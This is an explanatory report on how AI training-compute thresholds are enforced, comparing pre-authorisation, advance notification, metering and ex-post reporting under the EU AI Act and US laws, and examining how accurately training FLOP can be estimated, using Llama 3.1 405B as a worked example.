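# Enforcing AI compute thresholds: approval before a job runs, reporting afterwards, and the accuracy of training compute estimates

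## What a compute threshold is and how one can be enforced

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations used in training an AI model, above which a legal duty or prohibition applies. Training is the very large calculation, run on thousands of specialised chips, that produces the model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, once its training has taken more than 10^25 operations, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting duties above 10^26 operations, ten times as many, until President Trump revoked it on returning to office. Some proposals go further and would forbid training above a set number of operations, or allow it only with a permit.

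A legislator who sets a compute threshold must also decide how to enforce it. Under pre-authorisation, a training job may start only if its estimated compute fits within the remaining compute budget. Under ex-post reporting, the developer trains first and then states how much compute the job used. Pre-authorisation has to rely on a forecast, which ought to be less accurate than the record available for ex-post reporting. However, the model already exists by the time the developer reports.

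### Training compute and FLOP

The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers held in a computer's version of scientific notation. Training compute is the total number of these operations used in training. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, compares the total to the distance a car has travelled, and on that analogy the rate is the car's speed.

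*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a worked example using the Nvidia A100, a common AI chip. Its peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that speed, reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, for instance 5,300 A100s running for ten weeks, and 10^26 would take ten times as many chip-weeks. Real runs need more chips or more time because they achieve only part of the peak speed, a share called utilisation.

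Confusing total compute with compute per second causes problems in enforcement. The revoked US order also required anyone who possessed a computing cluster above a certain capacity per second to report it, whether or not anyone trained a model on it. A cap on speed does not limit total compute, since a slower cluster can perform as many operations by running for longer.

Developers can calculate total training compute from the model's size and the amount of training data (an architecture-based estimate) or from the number of chips, their speed, their running time and their utilisation (a hardware-based estimate). The EU counts cumulative compute, which includes compute used later to improve the model before release, while Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run.

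### Why regulators filter by compute

A regulator cannot test a model before it exists, so to act early it needs a measure that is available early. Heim and Koessler argue for using training compute because it correlates indirectly with risk. More training compute goes with lower prediction error (a regularity known as a scaling law), lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability can bring greater risk. Each of these correlations is loose, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

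Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute are mostly practical. Companies plan large runs carefully because chips are expensive, so they have an estimate of compute before they begin. With the same algorithms, a developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold gets a less capable model. Cloud companies can check how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or its data. A compute threshold also exempts small organisations, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10^25 operations and about $70 million for 10^26. (They assume an optimistic $1.80 an hour for an Nvidia H100 and leave out staff and all earlier experiments.) Capability tests track risk better, but they can't be run until there is a model to test.

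The link between compute and capability has weakened since legislators chose the thresholds. When the EU drafted its Act, pre-training made up 90–99% of training compute, according to a joint 2025 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, and a Google DeepMind policy newsletter. Developers have since found that a modest amount of further training in step-by-step reasoning can make a model much more capable. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, while o1-high, which the essay takes to be the same model with reasoning training and more time to think, scored 77%. The essay's guess is that the reasoning training used less than a tenth as much compute as the original pre-training. If that is right, a model below the threshold can easily outperform one above it. The essay still considers compute useful for choosing which models deserve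 scrutiny, since developers decide roughly how much to use in advance and auditors can examine it afterwards.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identified xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Unless the threshold rises too, this growth strains pre-authorisation more than reporting, because a regulator can file 200 reports fairly easily but would have to examine 200 applications while expensive clusters stand idle.

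Heim and Koessler argue that crude measures such as compute thresholds should carry light and reversible duties, and that stricter duties call for higher thresholds. On that view, crossing 10^25 can justify a notification or a safety evaluation, but hardly a refusal. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues for audits before training, which would burden few firms because only a few companies can carry out frontier runs, and only once or twice a year. Only developers who accept oversight would have authority to train. The two positions are fairly close, because an audit triggered by a threshold still leaves the decision to a human examiner who has more evidence than one number. An automatic refusal is harder to justify because it rests on that number alone, so the accuracy of the estimate matters most there.

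### Wrongful blocks and missed exceedances

An inaccurate estimate can harm either side. A **wrongful block** happens when an official refuses a job that would have stayed within the limit. According to Epoch AI's list of large models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B took about 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but when Epoch tested a method that infers compute from benchmark scores, it gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An official who relied on the second figure to enforce a limit of 10^25 FLOP would have refused a run that would have used about a fifth less compute than the limit allowed. This example only illustrates the effect of an error that size, because officials couldn't use the method to approve runs in advance, when there are no benchmark scores yet.

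A **missed exceedance** is a job that exceeds the limit even though its estimate or report put it below. Suppose a developer wins approval for a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP under the same limit. Near the end the model is still improving, so the team trains it on 20% more data, which brings the total to 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate was honest and correct for the original plan, but nobody outside the company learns of the change unless someone compares the final figure with the approved one.

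Epoch's list, which stops in mid-2025, has 33 models with an estimated 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch names another 22 that it believes fall below that line but cannot confidently rule out. This uncertainty is an outsider's, since Epoch works from public information and the developers know far more.

### Four points at which a rule can act

Pre-authorisation takes place before a training run and ex-post reporting after it. Two other designs fall between them. Under advance notification, the developer must tell the regulator that a model will cross the threshold but does not have to wait for permission. Metering counts operations while the job runs and stops it at the limit.

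| Design | Who acts | When | On what number | If the number is too high | If the number is too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-authorisation | A regulator, or a cluster operator applying its rule | Before the job starts | An estimate of the planned run | Wrongful block | The job starts and may pass the limit |
| Advance notification | The developer | Once it expects to cross the threshold | The developer's own forecast | An unnecessary notice | A late notice, or none |
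| Metering with a stop | The cluster operator, or a mechanism in the chips | During the job | A running count | A lawful job halts partway | The job continues past the limit |
| Ex-post reporting | The developer | After the job ends | Measured or reconstructed use | Duties attach to a model below the threshold | Missed exceedance |

Pre-authorisation is the only one of the four that can prevent the whole run, but it relies on the least information. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which included approval by an authority before training. A domestic proposal in the US, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have required developers of high-compute models to submit a safety plan and obtain a permit. Computing centres that already ration their machines often pair approval with a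 ledger. The ledger deducts a job's estimated compute when the job enters the system (a reservation) and later replaces the estimate with measured use (reconciliation).

Under advance notification, a mistaken forecast does little harm, because training goes ahead either way. The EU duty is of this kind. The European Commission's text of *Article 52* requires a provider to give notice within two weeks of knowing that its model will meet the condition. The notice gives the regulator time to prepare but does not in itself give it power to delay the run, and a developer who expects to finish just under the threshold does not have to notify the regulator.

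Metering counts compute as it is used instead of relying on a forecast, so a change of plan halfway through a run is no longer a problem. But the meter has to identify which chips are working on the same model. A developer who splits a run across two data centres, or stops it and resumes under a new name, could show two modest totals instead of one large one. A false alarm also costs the developer more during a run than before it starts, because the work done so far has already been paid for, though a team that saves its progress regularly loses mainly time rather than results. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare contain parts of such a system, including on-site inspectors, devices that verify what chips are doing, limits on chip speed and remote kill-switches. A working meter for a legal FLOP total would have to combine several of these.

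Reports filed after a job has run can draw on the best information, such as the chip-hours that a cloud company billed to its customer, but whether the regulator sees those records depends on the rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, and that none has an independent technical means of checking them. By the time a report arrives, someone may also have published or stolen the model's weights (the numbers that training produced), and the model can't then be recalled.

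Errors are likely to be biased in any of these designs. A developer near the limit benefits from a low figure, whether it is a forecast or a report, and will tend to resolve real uncertainty in its own favour. Pre-authorisation with a shared budget gives developers some reason to estimate higher, because a job that runs past its reservation may lose its place. A regulator can also combine designs by admitting a job on an estimate, metering it as it runs and requiring a final report. Each later stage would then catch some of the errors from the one before.

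### Two meanings of a threshold on deployment

People also use "compute threshold" in two quite different senses when they discuss deployment, the stage at which users gain access to a model.

In one sense the threshold is still set in training compute, and the rule simply takes effect at release. A framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King, for example, would combine a compute threshold with licensing before deployment. An advantage over pre-authorisation is that training has finished, so the authority can base its decision on measured compute use. It can still refuse approval, but it cannot prevent the developer from keeping the model and using it internally.

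In the other sense, the rule limits inference compute, the operations a finished model performs to answer requests. A single answer takes far less compute than training, but all the answers from a widely used system can together take several orders of magnitude more. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviews the EU, US and UK regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. He considers this a serious gap because developers can raise a model's capability after training by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. He suggests that a capability needing 10^26 training FLOP in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference, but he offers this hundredfold saving as an illustration, without measurements to support it.

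Enforcing a limit on inference would also differ from enforcing one on training. A training run is one long job for a large, identifiable customer, while inference consists of many small requests, many of them from other programs. A limit would need to specify whether it applies to one request, one customer or the whole service. If a request is refused by mistake, the user loses one answer. But a user can spread requests over many accounts, which is much easier than hiding a training run that fills half a data centre.

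### The kinds of evidence

A direct comparison of blocking and reporting would apply both rules to the same training runs, with their true compute known, and count how often each rule wrongly blocked a run or missed one that exceeded the threshold. Each available kind of evidence addresses part of this comparison.

Legal texts specify who must act, when they must act, and which operations count, but they don't show whether anyone complies. The size of the errors in compute estimates has to come from measurement studies, such as the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, which compares hardware-based estimates with estimates from a model's parameters. Theory can then be used to determine which rule does less harm, given the size of the errors and the harm caused by each kind of mistake,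 but the answer is only as reliable as those inputs.

Job schedulers, the programs that allocate time on large computers, show that software can refuse work based on an estimate, routinely and at scale. However, their budgets are usually in chip-hours or money, and their users have less reason to deceive than a company facing a legal prohibition. Tests of outside verification address deception directly by checking whether an inspector who does not trust the developer could detect a false figure. These results can be combined, for instance by putting measured errors into a theoretical model of the two rules, but the outcome is an inference about how the rules would perform, and a weakness in any part weakens that inference.

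## What the laws and proposals require

Laws passed so far use compute thresholds to decide which developers owe extra duties, but let developers decide whether to train a model. The EU AI Act requires developers to give notice at 10^25 FLOP. California and New York impose safety duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Some bills and treaty proposals would require approval before training, and some of these would also ban training above a fixed amount of compute.

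### When the EU requires notice

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. Its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how it interprets those rules. The guidelines do not bind developers, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

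The Commission uses two compute thresholds. It will usually treat a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose if the model can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The provider (roughly, the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name) must then document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, and the provider must also evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Compute is not the only criterion. A model that can only transcribe speech is outside the rules even at 10^24 FLOP, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its compute is below 10^25 FLOP.

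A provider has two weeks to notify the European Commission, starting when the model crosses the threshold or when the provider learns that it will. For most large runs, the two weeks start before training begins. The Commission reasons that companies can estimate the total compute in advance because they allocate chips well before a large run, and it expects them to do so. If the estimate reaches 10^25 FLOP, the provider should notify. If the estimate is lower, the provider should track actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life, and notify if the total reaches the threshold.

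These instructions are somewhat unclear about estimates just below the threshold. The Commission writes that notice may be due once crossing the threshold is "reasonably likely", but its step-by-step instructions consider only whether the estimate reaches the threshold. Suppose a developer expects to use 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, give or take 10%. If every value in that range is equally likely, the run has about a one-in-four chance of crossing. Under the step-by-step instructions, the developer would only have to monitor its compute use. A cautious company would probably notify the Commission anyway, since a notice does not delay the run.

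The EU rule gives good warning of runs that developers planned to be large, but much less warning of runs that grow. In the earlier example, a developer plans a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and then adds 20% more data. If the original run took 60 days, the extra training takes about 12. Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires notice "without delay" and at most two weeks after the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. The run could therefore end before the two-week deadline.

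The notice must state the estimated compute to two significant figures, for example 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider arrived at it, including any approximations. Since the Commission tolerates an error of 30%, the second digit often means little. The description of the method is more useful because officials can check it.

### Contesting the classification

A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue, in the same notice, that the model does not pose systemic risk. The obvious argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced models. The European Commission asks for benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished, and strongly advises the provider to include details such as the number of parameters and the amount of training data. The provider has the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.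 Safeguards don't count in its favour, because the Commission holds that a model with good safeguards still poses risks that the provider must manage.

At this stage, the Commission will also consider how far the model's training compute exceeds the threshold. If two models have similar benchmark scores, one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP has a better case for avoiding classification than one trained with 5 × 10^25. "Most advanced" refers to the models that lead when the provider gives notice, so a model that would have been near the frontier in 2023 might avoid classification in 2026. Its provider would still have to notify the Commission and make the argument, unless the Commission raises the threshold, as the Act allows.

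Training can continue while the Commission decides, but the duties still apply. If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the duties end when the provider learns of the decision, although it must notify again if the facts change substantially. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its response. If a model turns out not to belong in the category, its provider will have done some paperwork and carried out unnecessary duties for a time, which is far less harmful than a wrongful block.

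If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of it, and the duties then apply from when the model crossed the threshold. This makes the provider answerable for the missed period, but nobody can retroactively assess the risks of a finished run.

The Commission can also designate a model for its capabilities or impact when nobody has broken a rule. In that case, the duties start only when the provider learns of the decision, and the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months. The Commission can use this power to cover a highly capable model whose compute stayed below the threshold. It can also eventually cover a dangerous model whose compute was underestimated, provided that officials find out about the model some other way.

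### Fines and other EU powers

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 101*. The 3% limit is the higher of the two when turnover exceeds €500 million, and a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaching the Act, which would include failing to submit a required notice. It can also fine a provider for answering a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, or for denying officials access to a model they want to evaluate.

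In each case the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. That should protect a developer whose careful estimate turns out to be wrong. A developer that never made an estimate, or stopped tracking compute after making a low one, would have a much weaker defence. The provider can respond to the Commission's preliminary findings before any fine, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

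The European Commission has stronger powers over a finished model than over a planned one. Under *Article 93*, it can ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised serious concern, so it can't use this power on a planned model.

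Neither Article 52 nor Article 93 contains a power to refuse the initial training run. A lawyer might argue that risk reduction could include halting further training of an existing model, since the Commission treats everything from the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model's life.

The European Commission's powers also took effect in stages, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, but it could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This exempts many models for now, including any of the 33 on Epoch AI's list at or above 10^25 FLOP that were already on the EU market.

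### Reporting duties in the United States

Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, models above 10^26 FLOP. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule to implement this. Companies would have reported every quarter on training runs above 10^26 FLOP and computing clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s, including any they planned for the next six months. A cluster just large enough to report could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 12 days at peak speed, so reports on past activity alone would often have arrived after such a run had ended. Advance notice would therefore have come mainly from the duty to report plans, and a company could have gone ahead once it had reported. The department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

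California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It covers developers who have trained such a model and those who have started a training run that they intend to take past that total. They must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

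New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same threshold. It gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither the California law nor the New York law lets regulators refuse a training run.

| Instrument | Design | Threshold | When the duty arises | Maximum penalty | Status |
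|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Advance notification | 10^25 FLOP | Within two weeks of crossing, or of knowing that the model will cross | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Notice required since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
| Executive Order 14110, with the proposed Commerce rule | Advance notification in quarterly reports | 10^26 FLOP, or a cluster above 10^20 FLOP/s | Each quarter, covering plans for the next six months | None in force | Order revoked in January 2025 |
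| California SB 53 | Safety duties for developers above the threshold | 10^26 FLOP | At release, and within 15 days of a critical incident | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety duties for developers above the threshold | 10^26 FLOP | Within 72 hours of a safety incident | $1 million, then $3 million | In force from January 2027 |

Of these instruments, the EU's comes closest to pure ex-post reporting, because providers must record the compute they used in their technical documentation and hand it over if the Commission asks. Officials could compare that record with the original notice, as a computing centre compares a reservation with measured use. In California, developers decide for themselves whether they meet the threshold and do not have to send their compute totals to anyone. If a developer wrongly decides that its model falls just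 short of 10^26 FLOP, the state has no routine way to find out.

### Inference compute

All of these thresholds count training compute. Ansari finds that the EU, US and UK regimes attach no duty to inference, and the same is true of the thresholds in California and New York. Ansari draws on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, who describe four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a training threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a model the developer already has, and spending more compute on each answer. A regulator could try to catch the first three by counting more of a model's training history. The fourth, extra inference, involves no further training, so even a perfect count of training compute would not include it.

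An EU notice can fall due before a training run starts, so Ansari slightly overstates the case in writing that current regimes impose their duties when the run is complete. The EU rules also partly cover deployment. Once a model counts as posing systemic risk, its provider must keep assessing the risks for as long as the model is in use, and would have to take into account any decision to let the model reason for much longer. But no amount of inference creates a duty to notify, so a provider whose model took 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train can run it on any number of chips without telling the Commission.

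Cloud companies could in principle help close this gap. Ansari cites a proposal by Egan and Heim that the US government require these companies to verify the identity of customers who use large amounts of compute for AI development, as banks do for their customers. Ansari thinks nobody has worked out how to apply such checks to inference, and monitoring individual requests would intrude much further on users' privacy.

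### Proposals for permits and hard caps

Besides the US permit bill of 2024, the most specific plans for pre-authorisation are in proposals for international agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight of these proposals, four of which set numerical thresholds. Developers may not train above a strict threshold, and they need a licence or must accept monitoring to train above a regulated one.

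| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on speed | Authority approves runs in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) | 10^25 FLOP | None set | None set | No |
| Scher and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for post-training | 10^22 FLOP (monitoring) | Monitoring above the equivalent of 16 H100 chips | Yes |
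| Miotti and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Ban above 10^19 FLOP/s, licence above 10^17 | Yes |
| Aguirre, *Keep the Future Human* (2025) | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | Ban above 10^20 FLOP/s, licence above 10^18 | Yes |

The compute thresholds for the proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand, so the bans would affect very different sets of developers. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban training at the threshold where the EU requires only notification. Scher and colleagues' proposed limit would have ruled out Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, which used nearly eight times that much compute, according to Epoch AI. Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre, would still let a developer train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but only with a licence.

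Under Aguirre's scheme, a developer that overestimates its compute near the 10^25 FLOP threshold applies for a licence it did not need, and an official can consider the rest of the evidence. Near the 10^27 FLOP threshold, the same mistake wrongly blocks the run, because the official has nothing else to consider.

The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues has a cap but no authority that approves individual runs. It includes offline licensing, in which software built into a chip stops it from working without a valid licence. The licence applies to the chip rather than the planned run, so it does not by itself limit the total compute of a run that uses thousands of chips. The plan also includes on-site inspectors, and identity checks by companies that rent out compute. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and colleagues, 2025) includes advance approval but does not set a numerical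 limit.

The proposals by Scher and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre all combine advance approval with reports on compute use, and include a remote kill-switch.

A limit on a cluster's speed controls how quickly a developer can reach the cap on total compute. At the highest speed that Miotti and colleagues would permit, a cluster would need more than three years to reach their cap of 10^27 FLOP, even at full utilisation. Under Aguirre's numbers it would take about four months. The ratio of total compute to speed is the same for the licensing thresholds in each scheme, so an unlicensed cluster would need at least three years to reach 10^25 FLOP under Miotti's limits and four months under Aguirre's. Inspectors would have that long to notice an illegal run on a single cluster, though a developer that combined several clusters would reach the threshold sooner. A speed limit that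 covered every use of a cluster would also restrict inference, whereas none of the enacted thresholds do.

Lower caps are harder to enforce. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations per second, so 1,000 of them could pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days at peak speed, or within a month at 40% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 such chips, but that the cooling equipment of a site with 1,000 looks much like that of a hospital or a hotel. A limit of 10^27 FLOP is easier to enforce, since even 10,000 chips at full speed would need over three years to reach it. They do not specify what penalty should follow when inspectors detect a violation.

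In September 2026, OpenAI took the position that developers should make safety cases before they continue frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which a model improves by trial and error. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. Like pre-authorisation, this requirement could stop a run, but the decision would rest on safety evidence instead of a compute total. A model could pass or fail whether its training compute was well above or well below 10^25 FLOP, and an error in the compute estimate would not change the result.

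### The enforcement record up to December 2026

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose models, gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can now request technical documentation, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

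Mondaq describes two sets of requests. In one, the Office asked developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other, about training data summaries and copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. In October, Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It said the requests were about safety and security, which does not match Mondaq's more detailed account. The Commission has not named the companies, and a request for information is not a finding that anyone broke the law.

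Mondaq does not list compute totals among the subjects of the requests. The requests may still have covered them indirectly, since Mätzler takes the requests as a sign that the Office expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. If the Office used providers' own notices to decide who got those questions, a company that had wrongly placed its model below 10^25 FLOP would not have received them.

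The Office has other ways to learn of such a case. If a company's answers are inadequate, the Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. It has also opened a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other firms' models. The whistleblower tool may matter most for compute, because an engineer who worked on a run can know its true size even when nobody outside the company does.

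Four months of enforcement show that the Office was ready to ask questions soon after it gained the power to do so, but not how accurate the notices are. Providers submit the notices through a confidential platform, so outsiders can't count the late or missing ones. The absence of a public dispute could mean that providers comply or that nobody has caught the ones that don't.

The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, and a researcher could compare that list with Epoch AI's estimates. But a model that Epoch puts above 10^25 FLOP might be legitimately absent because Epoch's estimate is too high, the Commission accepted the provider's arguments that the model poses no systemic risk, or the model dates from before August 2025. To establish that a required notice was missing, the Commission would still need the developer's own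 records.

None of the laws described above lets an official refuse a training run, so there are no refusals to compare with the EU's notices. Under a working permit system, a regulator could fairly easily find approved runs that exceeded the limit, by checking each run's measured compute against its estimate. Wrongly refused jobs would be harder to count, because a job that never runs has no actual total to check. To estimate their number, the regulator would have to let a sample of refused jobs run under a meter that stopped them at the limit, and see how many finished before reaching it.

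## How accurately training compute can be estimated

Developers have to calculate training compute from other quantities, because no standard tool counts every operation in a large run. In a comparison of 23 models, hardware-based and architecture-based estimates differed by about 40% on average. Estimates this close can show whether most models are above or below 10^25 FLOP, but they can't settle it for a model near the threshold. Outsiders who guess the inputs can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

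### The hardware-based estimate

A chip with a peak speed of H operations per second can perform at most H × L operations in L seconds, and N such chips can perform N times as many. Real runs achieve only a share of this, the utilisation U, so the training compute C is:

C = N × L × H × U

The European Commission tells developers to calculate the compute for each period separately and add the results if the number of chips changes during the run. For a cluster with several types of chip, developers use a weighted average of the peak speeds.

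Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters that Meta released in July 2024, is a good example because Meta published almost all the formula's inputs, which few developers do. Meta's model card reports 30.84 million hours of H100 time, so N × L is 1.11 × 10^11 chip-seconds. NVIDIA puts the H100's peak speed at 989 trillion operations per second for the 16-bit numbers that Meta used. The chips would have performed 1.10 × 10^26 operations if they had run at peak speed throughout.

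*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper, reports a utilisation of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% in a stage that used very long texts. The model card does not break down the hours by stage, so the estimate ranges from 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 38% utilisation to 4.7 × 10^25 at 43%, with 4.5 × 10^25 at 41%.

### The architecture-based estimate

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, the model uses its parameters to predict the next token. It multiplies each parameter by one number and adds the result to a running sum, so a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token.

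In the backward pass, the training software works out how to change the parameters to improve the prediction. For each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters and on the layer's inputs. It needs the second calculation to work out the changes for the previous layer. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* (2022) explains that each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The backward pass therefore takes about four operations per parameter. Changing the parameters adds relatively few operations, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of text.

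This makes six operations per parameter per token. With P active parameters and D training tokens:

C = 6 × P × D

Meta's model card says only that training used more than 15 trillion tokens, which implies at least 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the 405-billion-parameter model. Meta's paper gives a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, equivalent to about 15.6 trillion tokens.

Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025), in a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), use 3.8 × 10^25 as the result of the simple formula. They get 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation that includes attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to the others in the text. For this model, NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 operations for a text of 8,192 tokens, about 9% more than the simple formula gives.

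| Calculation for Llama 3.1 405B | Main inputs | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Simple architecture-based | 15 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Simple architecture-based | 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Detailed architecture-based, by Erben and colleagues | Adds attention and long texts | 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP |
| NVIDIA's count, scaled up | 15.6 trillion tokens in texts of 8,192 | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
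| Hardware-based | 38% utilisation | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware-based | 41% utilisation | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Hardware-based | 43% utilisation | 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP |

The highest figure is about 30% above the lowest. This makes no difference under EU law, because all of them are more than three times the threshold. But if Meta had trained a model with a quarter of the compute, whether it crossed the threshold would depend on the estimation method. The simple formula would give 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, the detailed calculation just over 10^25, and the hardware-based estimate 1.13 × 10^25.

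Part of the gap comes from attention, which the simple formula leaves out. The rest may be chip time that Meta spent on restarts or on further training after the main run.

### Utilisation

Chips fall short of their peak speed mostly because they wait for data from memory, for other chips, or for an earlier step to finish. Utilisation is therefore the hardest input to know without access to the run. Erben and colleagues give 20–60% of peak speed as the usual range for language models, citing Epoch AI's 2022 guide.

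The guide draws on a small and mixed set of utilisation figures. Researchers from NVIDIA, Stanford and Microsoft achieved 43–52% when they were trying to raise utilisation, and Google trained its LaMDA model at 56.5%. Another paper reported 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3. Some other figures, including 33% from OpenAI, were assumptions. More recently, *Estimation*, which documents how Epoch AI fills in its model database, gives 30–50% as typical of large runs. When Epoch AI studied the growth of training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 models. Among those, utilisation rose about 10% a year, so a range from 2022 may now be somewhat low.

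If a run's utilisation is unknown, the estimate of its compute can vary widely. Llama's chip-hours would give 2.2 × 10^25 to 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP at 20–60% utilisation. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would give 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

A regulator might have a cloud company's billing records but no utilisation figure. If the chips could have performed more than 5 × 10^25 operations at peak speed, the run passed the 10^25 threshold even at 20% utilisation. If they could have performed fewer than about 1.7 × 10^25, the run stayed below the threshold even at 60%. Between those figures, the regulator can't tell from the billing records alone whether the run passed the threshold.

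A developer's own utilisation figure is much more precise, but it is usually calculated from the model's architecture. NVIDIA's instructions are to count the operations the model needs for a batch of text, then divide by the number the chips could have performed at peak speed in the time the batch took. When that figure is put into the hardware-based formula, the number of chips and their peak speed cancel out, leaving operations per batch multiplied by the number of batches, which is the architecture-based estimate. Close agreement between a developer's two estimates is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because it mainly confirms that the developer recorded its chip-hours and training steps consistently.

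### How far the two methods differ

Erben and colleagues say the two methods differ by at most a factor of two, even when researchers have to guess some of the inputs. They cite Epoch AI's 2022 guide. In an appendix, Epoch AI made both estimates for "a few models" and found a maximum difference of 1.7 times, described elsewhere in the guide as within a factor of two, but that is too few models to establish a maximum in general.

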